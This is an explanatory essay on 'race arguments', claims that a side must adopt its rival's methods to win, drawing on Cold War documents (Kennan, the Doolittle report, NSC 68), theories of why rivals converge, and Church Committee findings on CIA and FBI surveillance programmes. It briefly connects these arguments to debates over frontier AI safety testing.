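# Race arguments that justify adopting the practices of the rival they oppose

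## What is the argument, and what does it assume?

A race argument is a claim that one side in a contest must drop a restraint, or adopt a practice of its rival, because it will otherwise lose to that rival. A restraint is a law, rule or custom that keeps a side from using a method it could otherwise use. Officials have made race arguments for secret operations abroad, surveillance at home and emergency rule in wartime, and they now make them for building artificial intelligence with fewer safety checks. Many race arguments are unremarkable, such as an army's case for matching the range of its opponent's guns. They become a problem when the restraint is part of what the side says it is defending against the rival, here called the protected value, which may be free speech, privacy or the rule of law. For example, a government that proposes to beat a police state by censoring newspapers or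 ignoring its own courts is itself putting the protected value at risk.

American officials disagreed about this early in the Cold War, and two of their texts give opposite answers.

### Kennan and Doolittle

*George Kennan's 'Long Telegram'* (1946) is a cable that Kennan, the American diplomat then in charge of the Moscow embassy, sent to Washington to explain Soviet conduct. He described "a police regime par excellence" with a network of underground influence abroad, run by people whose skill was "presumably without parallel in history". He still thought the United States could cope without a general war. He argued that the Soviets were "still by far the weaker force" compared with the whole Western world, that they usually withdrew when they met strong resistance, and that their system had yet to prove it could survive a change of leader. His advice was mostly about conduct at home: studying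 the rival coolly, telling the public the facts, and repairing the faults of American society. The greatest danger, he concluded, was that "we shall allow ourselves to become like those with whom we are coping."

The cable also contains a race argument that Kennan attributed to Soviet leaders, who told their people that hostile capitalist powers encircled the country. Kennan thought the encirclement was largely imaginary and that the claim served to justify the growth of the state's military and police power.

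In July 1954 President Eisenhower asked Lieutenant General James Doolittle and three other consultants to study the covert activities of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), meaning operations in which a government conceals its role. Doolittle, Franke and colleagues replied that September in *Report on the Covert Activities of the Central Intelligence Agency*. They wrote that the United States faced an implacable enemy bent on world domination by any means and at any cost. They argued that there were "no rules in such a game", that accepted norms of human conduct did not apply, and that Americans had to reconsider their ideas of "fair play" if the United States was to survive. They wanted a covert organisation that would be, "if necessary, more ruthless than that employed by the enemy". They called this a "fundamentally repugnant philosophy" and thought that the American people might have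 to understand and support it, although the report was top secret and Eisenhower had asked them to deliver it to him personally.

In *Managing Covert Political Action*, a later essay on the ethics of such operations, Barry found the panel's argument extreme in hindsight but consistent with several schools of thought at the time. He wrote that the communist threat afterwards became such a compelling rationale that many operations "needed no more specific justification", which meant that a general claim about the enemy had replaced a separate case for each measure.

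Kennan, like Doolittle, made a race argument, and he did so two years after his own warning. In a *Policy Planning Staff Memorandum* (1948) he called the Kremlin's political warfare, meaning its use of every means short of war to reach national aims, "the most refined and effective of any in history". He thought Americans were handicapped by their attachment to a basic difference between peace and war, and argued that they had to use their own covert resources. He asked for a secret directorate to run such operations. He cited the British Empire and the habits of European foreign ministries as models, as well as Moscow. Still, the historian Stephen Kotkin, writing in Princeton Alumni Weekly (2016), judged that Kennan's ideas "never were consistent", and this is a fair example. Intelligent people who know the danger of imitating a rival can still be persuaded to do it in a particular case.

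### The passage on means in NSC 68

In April 1950, between the two texts, the National Security Council issued *NSC 68*, a long statement of Cold War strategy that tries to hold both positions. Its passage on means begins by stating that a free society "is limited in its choice of means". *NSC 68* argues that compulsion negates freedom except when it enforces rights common to all, so force is a last resort. The need for force must be "clear and compelling", and the overwhelming majority must accept it as an "inescapable exception to the basic idea of freedom". Otherwise, free people may lose their capacity to recover after using it. *NSC 68* says that the Kremlin can choose whatever works, but "we have no such freedom of choice".

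A few paragraphs later, the drafters dropped almost all of these limits. They wrote that the integrity of the American system "will not be jeopardized by any measures, covert or overt ...", that serve to frustrate the Kremlin's design, and that the duty to live by American values does not forbid such measures, provided only that they are "appropriately calculated to that end" and not so excessive or misdirected "as to make us enemies of the people" rather than of their rulers.

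These provisos rule out very little. The sentence already covers only measures that serve to frustrate the Kremlin, so requiring proper calculation adds at most that someone should have thought the measure through. The proviso against excess concerns only "the people" whom "evil men" have enslaved, meaning the population under Soviet rule. It would allow a secret file on an American newspaper editor, because no one in Russia would ever feel its effects. Neither proviso requires an official to consider what a measure does to Americans. The conditions at the start of the passage did require that, but a covert measure can hardly meet the condition of majority consent, because voters cannot accept as inescapable something they have never heard of.

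The sweeping sentence can be read more charitably, because the same paper says earlier that the "real frustration of the Kremlin design" lay in preserving American integrity by affirming essential values in practice at home and abroad. On that definition, a measure that corrupted American institutions would not frustrate the Kremlin design, so the sentence is true. But it is then useless as guidance, because an official would have to know that a measure was harmless before he could apply it. The paper also quotes the *Federalist* on keeping means in proportion to the mischief, and it sensibly applies this rule to war, which it says should not become a war of annihilation. The rule is a weaker check on secret operations, because the paper says the mischief might be a global war or a Soviet campaign for limited objectives, and almost any single operation looks small next to either.

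In practice, officials got the permission without much of the limit. In its history of the CIA, the Senate's Church Committee, which investigated the agency in the mid-1970s, found that directives of 1950 and 1951 required more covert action "without establishing firm guidelines for approval".

### The argument in five steps

None of these writers set the reasoning out in full. Put together, their texts yield this:

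1. The rival threatens a protected value.
2. The rival has, or will gain, an advantage from some practice.
3. Adopting the practice would remove that advantage.
4. No less costly response would do.
5. The protected value will survive the adoption.

If all five hold, the side has a strong reason to adopt the practice, which can simply mean going without a restraint that the rival does not observe. The steps need different kinds of evidence, and people who make the argument tend to spend most of their effort on the threat, which is usually the easiest part to establish. Kennan, Doolittle's panel and *NSC 68* all described the Soviet Union as a threat to American freedom, but they recommended different responses.

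The argument works only if the rival's advantage is large enough to affect the outcome. In 1946 Kennan granted that the Soviets were better at underground work but denied that this made them stronger overall. The advantage also has to be real, but outsiders can seldom check this and insiders may not know. Doolittle and colleagues were certain of the enemy's aims, yet they reported that usable intelligence on Soviet capabilities and intentions was "still far short of our needs". A claim about a future advantage is a forecast, which is even harder to test.

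Even if a method gives a police state a real advantage, it may work badly in an open society. Kennan came to this view in *Morality and Foreign Policy* (1985), where he regretted having supported the American covert apparatus when it was new. He thought Americans could not keep secrets and that secret operations compromised their diplomacy elsewhere, which depended on an honesty he called "our strongest armor". The rival may also respond. In a security dilemma, one side's defensive steps look threatening to the other, which responds in kind and leaves both less safe. A rival that loses its advantage because its method was copied can therefore soon regain it, and by then both sides have given something up.

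The claim that no less drastic response would do can be tested by comparing the alternatives, and the Doolittle report contains material for that comparison. Slipping human agents across Soviet borders had produced "negligible" information, and the money spent and lives lost were prohibitive. The panel saw far more promise in intercepted communications and high-altitude reconnaissance, which required engineers more than ruthlessness. Barry proposed judging covert action by the rules of just war theory, including last resort and a reasonable prospect of success. These two rules correspond closely to the claims that no less drastic response would do and that the practice would work.

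The claim that the protected value will survive gets the least attention. Doolittle's panel did not address it, and *NSC 68* asserted it in a sentence. The Church Committee denied it in 1975, writing in the epilogue to its report on assassination plots that the United States "must not adopt the tactics of the enemy", because each use of wrong means lessens the inner strength that keeps the country free. Such gradual damage is hard to see in any one decision. Defenders of a measure often answer that it is temporary. They may ask for an emergency power, which lets a government exceed its ordinary legal limits only during a declared crisis, or offer a sunset clause, which ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. Such promises make survival more likely if governments keep them, so how often governments have done so matters a good deal to the argument.

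One can also reject the conclusion without disputing that the rival has an edge. Kennan conceded in 1985 that giving up covert operations might be a serious limitation, but said "it is a limitation with which we shall have to live". He allowed for rare exceptions, such as the American capture of the men who had seized the cruise ship *Achille Lauro*, but objected to making secret operations a routine function of government. He thought some restraints belonged to the character of the country, and that a country could reasonably accept some disadvantage to keep them. How much disadvantage it should accept depends on the size of the expected loss. A reader of *NSC 68* who believed that free society was at stake would not find Kennan's answer reassuring, so the dispute often returns to how far ahead the rival really is.

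### What the argument may recommend

Race arguments lead to three kinds of proposal, which people often treat as one. The mildest in form is to drop a restraint, since a side only stops following a rule and needs no new institution to do so. Doolittle made this kind of proposal when he asked Americans to reconsider "fair play". Many proposals about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, are also of this kind. The restraint they would drop is typically a test or a delay meant to check a model's alignment, which is whether it acts as its developers and users intend, including in situations it was not trained on. A Pentagon memorandum on AI made a case of this kind in 2026.

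Copying a specific method goes further, because it requires building an organisation to carry it out. Examples include Kennan's directorate and the surveillance programmes that American agencies later ran against their own citizens. Kennan had asked for a director and a staff of eight. The government created what became the Office of Policy Coordination, housed in the CIA. By the Senate committee's figures, it grew from 302 employees in 1949 to 2,812 in 1952, with another 3,142 contract workers overseas, and its budget rose from $4.7 million to $82 million. The Korean War drove much of this growth, but so did the office's practice of judging officers by the number and importance of the projects they started. Kennan testified in 1975 that the office "did not work out at all the way I had conceived it", since he had wanted something for occasional use. Corke, in *George Kennan and the Inauguration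 of Political Warfare*, holds him more responsible, arguing that he was crucial to both the creation of covert operations and their expansion from 1948 to 1950. Either way, the office was soon running continuous operations around the world, which its founders had not intended. The spread of a measure from its first target to people or purposes it was not adopted for is called scope creep.

The most far-reaching proposal is to copy a form of government control. In *Letter From Eisenhower to John Foster Dulles*, Eisenhower told his secretary of state he feared that the long contest might lead Washington to impose political and economic controls amounting to "a dangerous degree of regimentation". In the present rivalry with China, the usual comparison is with military-civil fusion, the Chinese policy of making the technology of civilian companies and universities available to the armed forces.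 One disputed American instrument is the supply-chain risk designation, a government finding that a supplier endangers national security, which bars or limits the use of that supplier in government work.

Some of these proposals are easier to undo than others. A legislature can restore a rule it has dropped, but an agency with thousands of employees is harder to close because it will defend its budget. Controls over companies, the press or the courts are the hardest to undo because they weaken the people who would have to reverse them, so anyone who recommends such controls needs the strongest case that the protected value will survive.

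Much of what one side learns from a competitor raises none of these problems. Most of the Doolittle report consists of ordinary management advice, such as dismissing weak staff, recruiting better ones, keeping at least a tenth of covert personnel in training, and simplifying an overgrown headquarters. Rivalry with the Soviet Union gave the panel a reason to want these changes, but they threatened no American freedom, so nobody needed to show that freedom would survive them. The panel's recommendation to give all CIA personnel repeated lie-detector tests, whenever counterintelligence work required them, is harder to classify. It could be ordinary good management or a small step towards the rival's methods, depending on whether the privacy of government employees is one of the things the country says it is defending.

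## Why do rivals come to resemble each other?

A race argument assumes that officials can choose whether to copy a rival. Several writers have held that rivals grow alike for reasons that have little to do with arguments. In some accounts, competition eliminates the sides that fail to copy, while in others, people imitate an enemy out of fear, admiration or professional habit. If competition does eliminate every side that holds back, a race argument only describes what a side will have to do anyway. But if the copying comes from habit or an exaggerated picture of the enemy, officials will make race arguments even where the rival has no advantage.

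### Copying what works

The best-known explanation comes from the American political scientist Kenneth Waltz, in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). States have no government above them to settle their disputes, Waltz argued, so each has to look after itself. In a later essay, *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory*, he credited his predecessor Hans Morgenthau with seeing that people who compete for scarce goods without an arbiter will struggle for power, even if none of them has evil intentions. When one state finds a better way to fight, the others can copy it or fall behind, and those that fall behind may lose territory or their independence. Over time the competitors come to look alike.

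Waltz's main example was the Prussian general staff, a permanent body of officers who planned wars in peacetime. After Prussia defeated Austria in 1866 and France in 1870–71, the main continental powers and Japan copied it. Britain and the United States did not follow for more than thirty years because, Waltz argued, they stood outside the immediate arena of competition. This explanation is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because its defenders can always answer that a state that did not copy its rivals faced too little pressure. Clear evidence against Waltz would be a state that faced a serious threat, could adopt a method known to work, chose not to, and came to no harm.

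Later research on armies supports part of Waltz's account. In *Neorealism, States, and the Modern Mass Army* (2007), João Resende-Santos studied South America, where Chile hired a German officer in 1885 to rebuild its army on the German model. Argentina, which had border disputes with Chile, soon brought in German instructors too. Brazil felt less threatened and moved more slowly. The timing fits his account well, but Chile copied Germany, which was not its rival. Competition gives a state a reason to copy whatever works, so it gives no special reason to prefer an enemy's methods to those of a friend or a neutral country.

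Ireland fits his argument less well. Many men in its new army of the 1920s had just fought a successful guerrilla war against Britain, yet they built a small conventional force modeled on the British army, and it could not have stopped a British invasion. In a 2001 article on the Irish army, Theo Farrell attributed this to shared professional ideas about what a proper army looks like.

Michael Horowitz argued in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that states adopt a military innovation when they can pay for it and can reorganise their forces to use it. Few states, for instance, have mastered fighting with aircraft carriers. The Soviet Union never built a carrier fleet to match the American one and relied heavily on submarines and long-range missiles to threaten it. People who make race arguments often leave out this kind of response, which counters a rival's advantage without copying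 it. Copying may also have become harder. In a 2019 article on China's armed forces, Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argued that modern weapons are so complex that even a rich state with stolen designs struggles to reproduce them.

All this concerns armies, and Waltz gave much less reason to expect rivals' courts or newspapers to converge, which are what the troubling kind of race argument puts at risk. Prussia, for example, changed its society a good deal, partly to match the mass armies of revolutionary France, but kept its monarchy. After Napoleon crushed the Prussian army in 1806, reformers began to abolish serfdom, opened the officer corps to commoners and later introduced conscription.

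### The parable of the tribes

Andrew Bard Schmookler (1984), in *The Parable of the Tribes*, made a much broader claim. He asked readers to imagine several tribes living within reach of one another, all of them peaceful except one, which is ambitious for conquest. He saw four possible outcomes for a tribe that it threatens:

- *Destruction.* The aggressor kills the tribe's people and takes their land.
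- *Absorption.* The aggressor conquers the tribe and makes it serve the conqueror's purposes.
- *Withdrawal.* The tribe flees to some poor and remote place, and the aggressor takes over its old home.
- *Imitation.* The tribe defends itself successfully, but to do so it has to become more like the aggressor.

Schmookler argued that the ways of power spread in all four cases, so that "no one is free to choose peace". He modelled his theory on natural selection, which needs a variety of forms and a consistent test that some of them fail. He thought farming supplied both, because it let societies differ widely and expand until they collided. The test applied to everything that made a society strong, including its technology, political organisation, ideology and even the psychology of its people. He contrasted his theory with the common-sense view that people keep whatever customs suit them best.

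Only the tribe that imitates makes the choice that a race argument recommends. The fates of the other three show why its members might feel they have no choice. But Schmookler's list leaves out some options. The peaceful tribes outnumber the aggressor and could form an alliance, or one of them could find a defence the aggressor does not use. An alliance is also a way of organising power, as Schmookler could reply, but it need not resemble the aggressor. Kennan relied on the possibility of such an alliance in 1946 when he compared Soviet strength with that of the whole Western world.

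The theory is also difficult to test. If conquest, flight and successful defence all count as the spread of power, it is hard to think of a result that would count against it. Jack Miles, the editor who sponsored the book, later told Schmookler that confirmations of the parable were "hard to avoid", but confirmations that come so easily are weak support for a theory. A fair test would need some measure of a society's power other than its survival.

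Schmookler limited the theory in two ways. He described selection as slow, so that weaker societies might survive beside stronger ones for centuries. He also thought that conquest among modern societies, such as Soviet rule over eastern Europe, had not changed the culture of the conquered much. He expected large changes mainly where the winner won because of a cultural difference that made it more powerful. Both limits weaken the parable as support for a race argument. A process that takes centuries is poor evidence that a government must drop a restraint this year, and a side that wants to copy a practice would still have to show that the practice makes the rival strong.

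### The garrison state

Schmookler expected societies with strong leadership and tight organisation to displace those with looser structures and more local autonomy. If he was right, a long contest should push a free country towards central control. The political scientist Harold Lasswell had already described where this might lead in his 1941 article "The Garrison State". He feared a world of states in which "specialists on violence" were the most powerful group. Air power had exposed civilians to attack, so governments would organise whole populations for war. The new rulers would learn to manage industry and public opinion as well as armies. They would compel people to work, replace real elections with plebiscites and keep the fear of war alive to hold society together. Lasswell thought this probable but not certain, and said friends of democracy should try to prevent it.

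In his account, rival governments become alike because each responds to a permanent threat of war in roughly the same way, even if no one studies the enemy. The Cold War was a good test of this, since the threat lasted four decades and included nuclear attack.

*In the Shadow of the Garrison State* (2000), by the political scientist Aaron Friedberg, concludes that the United States did not become a garrison state. Friedberg accepted that war and the threat of war usually strengthen states, as governments raise taxes, draft soldiers, direct industry and dampen dissent. He argued that an old American suspicion of state power, built into the country's institutions and shared by many of its politicians, limited this growth. Congress never enacted the universal military training that President Truman asked for, and the government ended the draft in 1973. Congress also did not adopt the Commission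 on Government Security's 1957 proposals for a central office to run loyalty checks and for a law making it a crime for journalists to disclose classified information. Congress never formally passed a third proposal, to let courts hear wiretap evidence of subversion, but officials and courts gradually accepted part of it in practice.

America's relative safety, as well as its distrust of the state, could explain its limited mobilisation. Greg Domin (2002), who found Friedberg's book convincing, also mentioned the country's favourable geography and comparative lack of military threats. A country with an ocean on each side can distrust its army at less risk than one with Soviet divisions across the border. Because Friedberg studies only one country, he cannot fully separate the two causes. Still, American leaders did believe that they faced a mortal threat after the Soviet Union tested an atomic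 bomb in 1949, and they mobilised less than Lasswell's reasoning would predict.

Limited mobilisation may also have helped the United States win the Cold War. The Alexander Hamilton Society's guide to *In the Shadow of the Garrison State* contrasts American institutions that could correct their own mistakes with a Soviet system that put too much into its armed forces and eventually collapsed. If this is right, some of the restraints that looked like handicaps were strengths, and a side that gave them up to compete would have become weaker. The Soviet collapse had several causes, though, and evidence that the Soviets overspent on arms does not show how much American restraint contributed.

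Friedberg's evidence is strongest on taxes, conscription and industry, which legislators and voters could see and fight over. Popular suspicion of the state has much less effect on secret programmes. The United States could therefore avoid becoming a garrison state even though its intelligence agencies adopted some of the rival's methods and used them against American citizens.

### How fear produces copying

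The security dilemma, named by John Herz in 1950, can lead rivals to copy each other even when neither wants to attack. A government that cannot tell why its rival has built a weapon often finds it safest to build the same one, and the rival then takes this as a reason to build more.

Britain and Germany came to resemble each other in the battleships they built. Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought* in 1906, a ship so much faster and better armed than its predecessors that it made them obsolete, and Germany soon began to build its own. In 1909 the British government, afraid that Germany was secretly building faster than it had announced, agreed to order eight such ships instead of four. Germany turned out to have sped up much less than the British had feared.

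Race arguments are unusually persuasive here because acting on them produces evidence for them. If an official warns that the rival will soon have a weapon and persuades his own side to build it first, the rival may well build it in response and prove him right. Formal models of a race to build advanced AI rest on a related idea, that each developer takes less care because it fears losing.

Robert Jervis argued in "Cooperation under the Security Dilemma" (1978) that the strength of this pressure depends on whether attacking is easier than defending and whether other states can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. Where defence is easier and looks different from attack, a state can protect itself without frightening anyone. These conditions suggest that the dilemma explains some kinds of copying better than others. A covert operation abroad threatens the rival directly, so the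 rival has a reason to answer with one of its own. A file on a domestic newspaper editor does not make the rival any less safe, so if both governments keep such files, something else must explain it.

### Imitation inside movements and agencies

The historian Richard Hofstadter (1964), in *The Paranoid Style in American Politics*, thought that people could come to imitate a largely imaginary enemy. Under the heading "Emulating the Enemy", he described this in movements that saw history as the work of a vast conspiracy. The Ku Klux Klan, which hated Catholics, wore priestly robes and developed an elaborate ritual and hierarchy. The John Birch Society, an anti-Communist group founded in 1958, organised itself in cells and worked through front groups, as it believed Communists did. Other anti-Communist campaigners openly admired the Communists' discipline.

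Hofstadter explained the resemblance psychologically. Believers in a conspiracy pictured the enemy as "a kind of amoral superman" and attributed to him both what they wished to be and what they could not accept in themselves. Because they thought him wholly evil, they rejected compromise and sought a total victory they could not achieve, which made them more frustrated. On this account, copying the enemy satisfies a wish, so it should continue even where his methods do not work.

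Hofstadter's examples do not establish that much. A small group with many opponents may adopt cells for practical reasons, and he did not compare these movements with others that feared an enemy just as much but did not imitate it. He also quoted Senator Barry Goldwater, who wanted Americans to "analyze and copy the strategy of the enemy" because that strategy had worked and their own had not. Goldwater may have been wrong, but this is an ordinary claim about effectiveness that can be checked against the facts. Hofstadter granted that such writers often started from defensible judgements, since some Communists had found places in the government, and he called his broadest claim about this mentality a conjecture. His essay is most useful as a warning to ask for evidence when people describe a rival as all-powerful and without scruple, as Doolittle's panel nearly did.

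Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a sociologist who became a senator, argued in his 1978 *Commentary* essay "Imperial Government" that when one branch of the American government acquires a technique that gives it more power over the others, the others soon adopt it. He called this an "iron law of emulation". Congress, for example, set up its own budget office in 1974 during a fight with President Nixon over spending. But the executive had had one since 1921, so the copying can take half a century, and "iron law" is too strong a name for a tendency with such loose timing.

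Moynihan later extended the idea to foreign rivals in an appendix to the 1997 report of a commission on government secrecy, which he chaired. Allen Weinstein's *The Cult of Secrecy* describes how he expanded the appendix into a book. In the appendix, Moynihan mentioned a law that organisations in conflict become like one another, and applied it to the files that the CIA and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) kept on prominent Americans. The Soviet security service, the KGB, had specialised in such files. The practices were similar, but Moynihan did not show that American officials copied the KGB, and any police force that wants influence over politicians might think of keeping such files.

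In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), the sociologists DiMaggio and Powell distinguished three processes that make organisations alike. In the coercive process, a government or other powerful body pushes organisations into the same form. In the mimetic process, managers who are unsure what to do copy an organisation that seems successful. The normative process works through professions, whose members learn the same standards and carry them from one employer to the next, as Irish officers seem to have done. The mimetic process is the most relevant to race arguments. A secretive rival leaves officials very unsure what works, so by this reasoning they would be especially likely to copy it when they know least about its results.

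Competition can also make organisations less alike. In *Competitive Exclusion versus Mimetic Isomorphism*, Barnett, Xiao and Zhou contrast the theory that organisations imitate each other with an ecological theory that organisations competing for the same resources move apart, as two shops on one street may do better by selling different things. They noted that decades of studies had tended to confirm one theory or the other while hardly acknowledging that the two conflict. Neither is a theory of states, but the Soviet choice of submarines over carriers looks more like the ecological pattern. A race argument therefore can't assume that rivals generally converge.

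### When the rival cites your example

Rivals can copy each other, and each can use the other's conduct as an excuse. Miles recalled a Japanese memoir that said Japan saw its wartime empire in Asia as its own version of a Western colonial empire. He added that the West had no moral grounds to object. Japan had first industrialised to defend itself against Western powers, as Waltz or Schmookler would expect, but conquering its neighbours went well beyond self-defence, and the Western example gave Japan's leaders both a model and a justification for it.

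More recently, in 2012, Russia began to require non-governmental organisations to register as "foreign agents" if they received foreign money and engaged in what the law called political activity. President Putin and other officials compared this requirement with the American Foreign Agents Registration Act, which Congress had passed in 1938 with Nazi propagandists in mind. The American act, however, concerns people who act for a foreign government or other foreign principal at its request or under its direction. Under the 2012 Russian law, foreign funding could be enough, even if the donor had given no instructions.

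The comparison was stronger in 2017. That November the US Justice Department made the company behind the American channel of RT, the Russian state broadcaster, register under the 1938 act. Within two weeks Putin signed a law extending the foreign-agent label to media outlets, and in December Russia applied it to Voice of America and Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty, which the American government funds. This was plainly retaliation for the American decision. But by the end of 2020 Russia had also put individual Russian journalists and activists on the media list, which it could hardly describe as a response to the treatment of RT.

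China made a similar appeal after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In January 2002 its government published a paper that presented its campaign against Uyghur separatists in the western region of Xinjiang, where there had been real attacks, as part of the worldwide fight against terrorism. Later that year the United States designated one Uyghur group, the East Turkestan Islamic Movement, as a terrorist organisation, which strengthened China's case. The United States removed the group from one of its terrorism lists in 2020, saying there had been no credible evidence for more than a decade that it still existed. China had launched a harsh "Strike Hard" campaign in Xinjiang in 1996, so the American war on terror cannot have been the original reason for its policy, but it gave China a better way to defend that policy abroad.

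Dates are thus one way to recognise a pretext, because a government cannot have been responding to something that had not yet happened. Another is scope, because the rival's action does not explain why a measure reaches people who have nothing to do with that action, as Russia's label eventually did. The strongest evidence would be whether a government drops its measure after the rival drops the one cited to justify it, but rivals seldom do, so this is hard to observe.

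Pointing out that a rival does the same thing can be a fair criticism even when the rival's conduct doesn't explain one's own. At Nuremberg after the Second World War, Admiral Karl Dönitz stood trial partly for Germany's submarine attacks on merchant ships. His lawyer obtained a statement from the American admiral Chester Nimitz that the United States had waged unrestricted submarine warfare in the Pacific from its first day in the war. Germany had begun its campaign earlier, so the American practice had not caused it. The tribunal nevertheless took Nimitz's answers and a British order of 1940 into account, and did not base any part of Dönitz's sentence on his breaches of the law of submarine warfare. A side deciding whether to adopt its rival's practice should consider that doing so will make it harder to hold the rival to the rule afterwards.

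## Which of its rival's methods did the United States use in the Cold War?

The Soviet government opened its citizens' letters, planted informers among its critics and sent people to labour camps for their opinions. Its agents killed exiled opponents abroad. In 1975 and 1976 the Church Committee found that American agencies had done some of the same things on a smaller scale, usually in secret and often illegally. This does not prove that they copied the Soviets, because American governments had jailed critics and deported radicals long before the Cold War.

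The programmes in this table all began as responses to a foreign threat. Most of the figures come from the Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976). The count of COINTELPRO actions comes from a separate study by the committee's staff, *COINTELPRO* (1976).

| Programme | Stated foreign threat | Method | Dates | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIA mail opening | Soviet spies and their contacts | Opening and photographing letters, mostly to and from the Soviet Union | 1953–1973 | Nearly 250,000 letters; an index of almost 1.5 million names |
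| SHAMROCK, run by the National Security Agency (NSA) | Hostile foreign governments | Collecting telegrams from three American companies | 1947–1975 | Millions of telegrams |
| Operation CHAOS, run by the CIA | Foreign influence on American protest | Keeping files on protesters and their contacts | 1967–1973 | About 7,200 files on Americans; 300,000 names indexed |
| COINTELPRO, run by the FBI | Soviet use of the American Communist Party | Secretly disrupting political groups | 1956–1971 | 2,370 approved actions |
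| FBI detention list | Spying and sabotage in a war or other emergency | Listing people to arrest | Figure from 1954 | At least 26,000 people |

Army intelligence also kept files on an estimated 100,000 Americans, and FBI headquarters alone had more than 500,000 domestic intelligence files.

### Letters and telegrams

The CIA's mail programme grew in small steps, which the Church Committee's *Domestic CIA and FBI Mail Opening Programs* (1976) traces from the agency's own memoranda. In 1952 CIA officers proposed only to copy the names and addresses on envelopes going to the Soviet Union. They already expected to do more, and wrote that once a team was in position its activities "could be extended gradually". The postal official in charge in New York told the CIA's agents not to open anything, and they agreed. By 1955 the agents were slipping letters out of the building, opening them overnight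 and returning them the next day. James Angleton, the CIA's head of counterintelligence, then asked for a room closed to postal workers so that his staff could open more. Agents worked mostly with a kettle and a narrow stick, and opened 832 letters in 1956 and 23,617 in 1967.

The CIA's targets also changed. Its watch list began with ten to twenty names. A 1957 memorandum limited the list to categories such as defectors, former CIA agents and suspected Soviet spies, but by the end it had about 600 names, including the American Friends Service Committee, a Quaker peace organisation, and the novelist John Steinbeck. The list accounted for only about a quarter of the letters opened. Agents with no training in foreign intelligence picked the rest, and one of them testified that the choice was a matter of "individual taste". The agency opened the mail of at least three senators, including Frank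 Church, the committee's future chairman. When a CIA officer raised the risk of embarrassment in 1971, the agency set up a separate file for politicians' letters and continued to open them.

The FBI learned its mail-opening technique from an ally, not from the Soviet Union. Shortly before the United States entered the Second World War, the ally's censors taught it to six FBI agents, who used it against enemy embassies in Washington. The FBI revived it in the early 1950s and opened at least 130,000 letters in eight cities before its director, Hoover, stopped the practice in 1966. During the Cold War, the FBI had a new target and a reason to continue. One FBI official gave that reason in terms close to a race argument, testifying that he had assumed the mail opening was "justified by what we had to do" for national security.

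Angleton defended the New York project as probably the most important overview of Soviet intelligence activity that his staff had. Many of his colleagues thought it produced little of use, and internal reviews in 1960 and 1969 were generally unfavourable. Senior officials knew that opening mail was illegal, but they worried mainly about what would happen if the public found out.

SHAMROCK took less effort than the mail programme because three private companies handed over copies of international telegrams, under an arrangement the army made at the end of the Second World War. The NSA, created in 1952 to intercept foreign communications, later took over the arrangement. The main aim was to find foreign governments' messages, but the companies also supplied telegrams that ordinary Americans had sent believing they were private. The Church Committee concluded that collecting millions of telegrams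 unrelated to foreign targets broke the Communications Act of 1934. SHAMROCK reached a great many people from the start, whereas the mail programme took several years to do so.

### Looking for a foreign hand

Operation CHAOS began in 1967, when the White House pressed the CIA for evidence of foreign influence on American protest. President Johnson suspected that foreign powers were behind the opposition to the Vietnam War, and it was reasonable to ask an intelligence service to check. The Church Committee described the operation's task as collecting all available information on foreign links to antiwar, racial and other protest, including the women's movement. The CIA told both Johnson and President Nixon that it had found little sign of foreign control, but the programme grew and continued for six years.

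The CIA could show that a foreign power was directing a protest movement by finding one paymaster. To rule this out, it had to look at everyone in the movement and everyone they knew. Even if officers found nothing, they might not have looked hard enough, so such an investigation had no natural end.

The FBI also investigated the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), the country's leading civil rights organisation, for connections with the Communist Party. In 1941, the first year of the investigation, an FBI office reported that the NAACP had a "strong tendency" to "steer clear of Communist activities". According to the Church Committee, the FBI found nothing to rebut that report but kept investigating for more than twenty-five years. Another field office concluded that an adviser to Martin Luther King was not a Communist sympathiser. Headquarters ordered it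 to continue investigating him, on the grounds that there was no substantial evidence that he was *anti*-Communist.

The detention list named people the FBI would arrest if the president declared a national emergency. In 1950 Congress passed a law that allowed such detention for likely spies and saboteurs, but the FBI, with the Justice Department's agreement, chose names by looser standards. In 1962 it put King on a related reserve list. No president ever ordered the arrests, so the list did far less harm than the Soviet camps. But the FBI had already chosen the people, few of whom knew it, so a single decision in a crisis could have done a lot of damage.

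### COINTELPRO, from Soviet agents to students

COINTELPRO, short for "counterintelligence program", is the committee's best-documented case of techniques being used beyond their original purpose. Counterintelligence usually means protecting one's own secrets and disrupting hostile spies. In COINTELPRO, the FBI used the same techniques against American political groups, which it tried to "disrupt" and "neutralize".

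William Sullivan, who ran the FBI's intelligence division for ten years, told the Church Committee, "We have used [these techniques] against Soviet agents. They have used [them] against us." He said the FBI then brought the methods home against any organisation it was targeting, and "did not differentiate". Sullivan had lost his job in a quarrel with Hoover, so he had a motive to make the FBI look bad. But he was describing his own work, and the committee's staff reached the same conclusion after studying more than 20,000 pages of FBI documents. His testimony does not mean that the FBI took its methods from the KGB, since both services had used them against each other's agents before the FBI turned them on other targets.

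The first target, the American Communist Party, had a real connection with the Soviet Union. The FBI had evidence that the party had been "blatantly" involved in Soviet espionage until the late 1940s, and believed that Moscow still used it for political and intelligence purposes. FBI offices occasionally harassed the party until August 1956, when Hoover approved a formal programme run from headquarters. Agents used informants to widen the split among American Communists over Nikita Khrushchev's denunciation of Stalin, and asked the tax authorities to investigate members in hiding. Until 1960 they targeted only party members.

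In March 1960 FBI headquarters told field offices to do more to keep Communists out of other organisations, from the NAACP to a local scout troop. At first agents usually warned a group's leader about the alleged Communist in it. Increasingly they also tried to discredit the group, often by planting a newspaper story. The targets came to include people who held positions that Communists also supported, such as school integration.

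In October 1961 the FBI set up a programme against the Socialist Workers Party, a small Trotskyist party hostile to the official Communists. The FBI had no evidence that the party spied for anyone, and one official called its members "home grown tomatoes". The FBI already had a programme against the other Communists and seems to have added this one out of fairness. In the order that set it up, the FBI complained that the party was promoting its views openly by "running candidates for public office".

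In 1964 the FBI added the Ku Klux Klan and similar groups to its targets. Klansmen were murdering civil rights workers, and the FBI kept almost entirely to the groups it had named and used relatively few of its most dangerous techniques on them, so this was not simply a spread of repression. But the programme involved no foreign enemy. Officials had defended the method as a response to Soviet espionage, and they were now using it as a general tool against domestic groups they thought dangerous.

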